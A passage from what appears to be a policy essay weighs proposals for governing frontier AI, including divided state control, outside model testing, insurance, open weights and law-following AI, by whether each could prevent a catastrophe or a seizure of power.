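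The first of these divisions is probably the weakest in the United States, because the same president appoints the heads of both kinds of agency and can now dismiss most of them. Third parties also depend on the executive if it controls their access. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the Trump administration blocked testers outside the United States, including Britain's AI Security Institute, from examining frontier models, though the institute had resumed its tests by October. A law guaranteeing access would make outside testers harder to exclude.

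Divided control could also be too slow in an emergency. One solution would be to let any one of the bodies delay a dangerous model for a few weeks, but require several to agree before the government could ban it permanently or keep it for its own use. A delay is easier to reverse if it turns out to be a mistake.

### How the proposals compare

| Proposal | Could it stop a catastrophe? | Could it stop a seizure of power? |
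|---|---|---|
| Defensive technology | Good prospects against hacking, weaker against pandemics | Makes spying and hacking harder |
| Resilience | Limits harm that people can recover from | Helps if courts and elections keep working |
| Liability and insurance | Discourages accidents a company could pay for | Hardly |
| Right to compute | No | Blocks some excessive state rules |
| Open models and a commons | Could make one more likely | Weakens exclusive access to AI |
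| Worldwide shareholding | Might reduce racing | Only if shares carry real votes |
| Law-following AI | Prevents some misuse | Yes, if the training is honest and the law is just |
| Bank-style supervision | Catches some accidents at large companies | Restrains companies, not officials |
| Divided state control | Yes, if somebody can act quickly | Yes, while the bodies stay independent |

Objectors cannot simply adopt the whole list, because some of the proposals undermine others. No insurer is likely to cover everything that strangers might do with a published model, so compulsory insurance could end open-weight frontier models. If developers published the weights of a law-following model, a ruler could copy it and train out its refusals. A strong national right to compute would make Buterin's emergency brake harder to impose.

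Other combinations work better. Supervisors can watch the few companies that build frontier AI, while filters and repaired software protect people from attackers the supervisors miss. But neither measure restrains the armed forces, which a ruler would most need for a coup. Buterin observes that safety laws usually exempt the military. Of the proposals in the table, only law-following AI and divided state control could directly limit how soldiers use AI, and both would depend on Congress being willing to impose those limits on the president.
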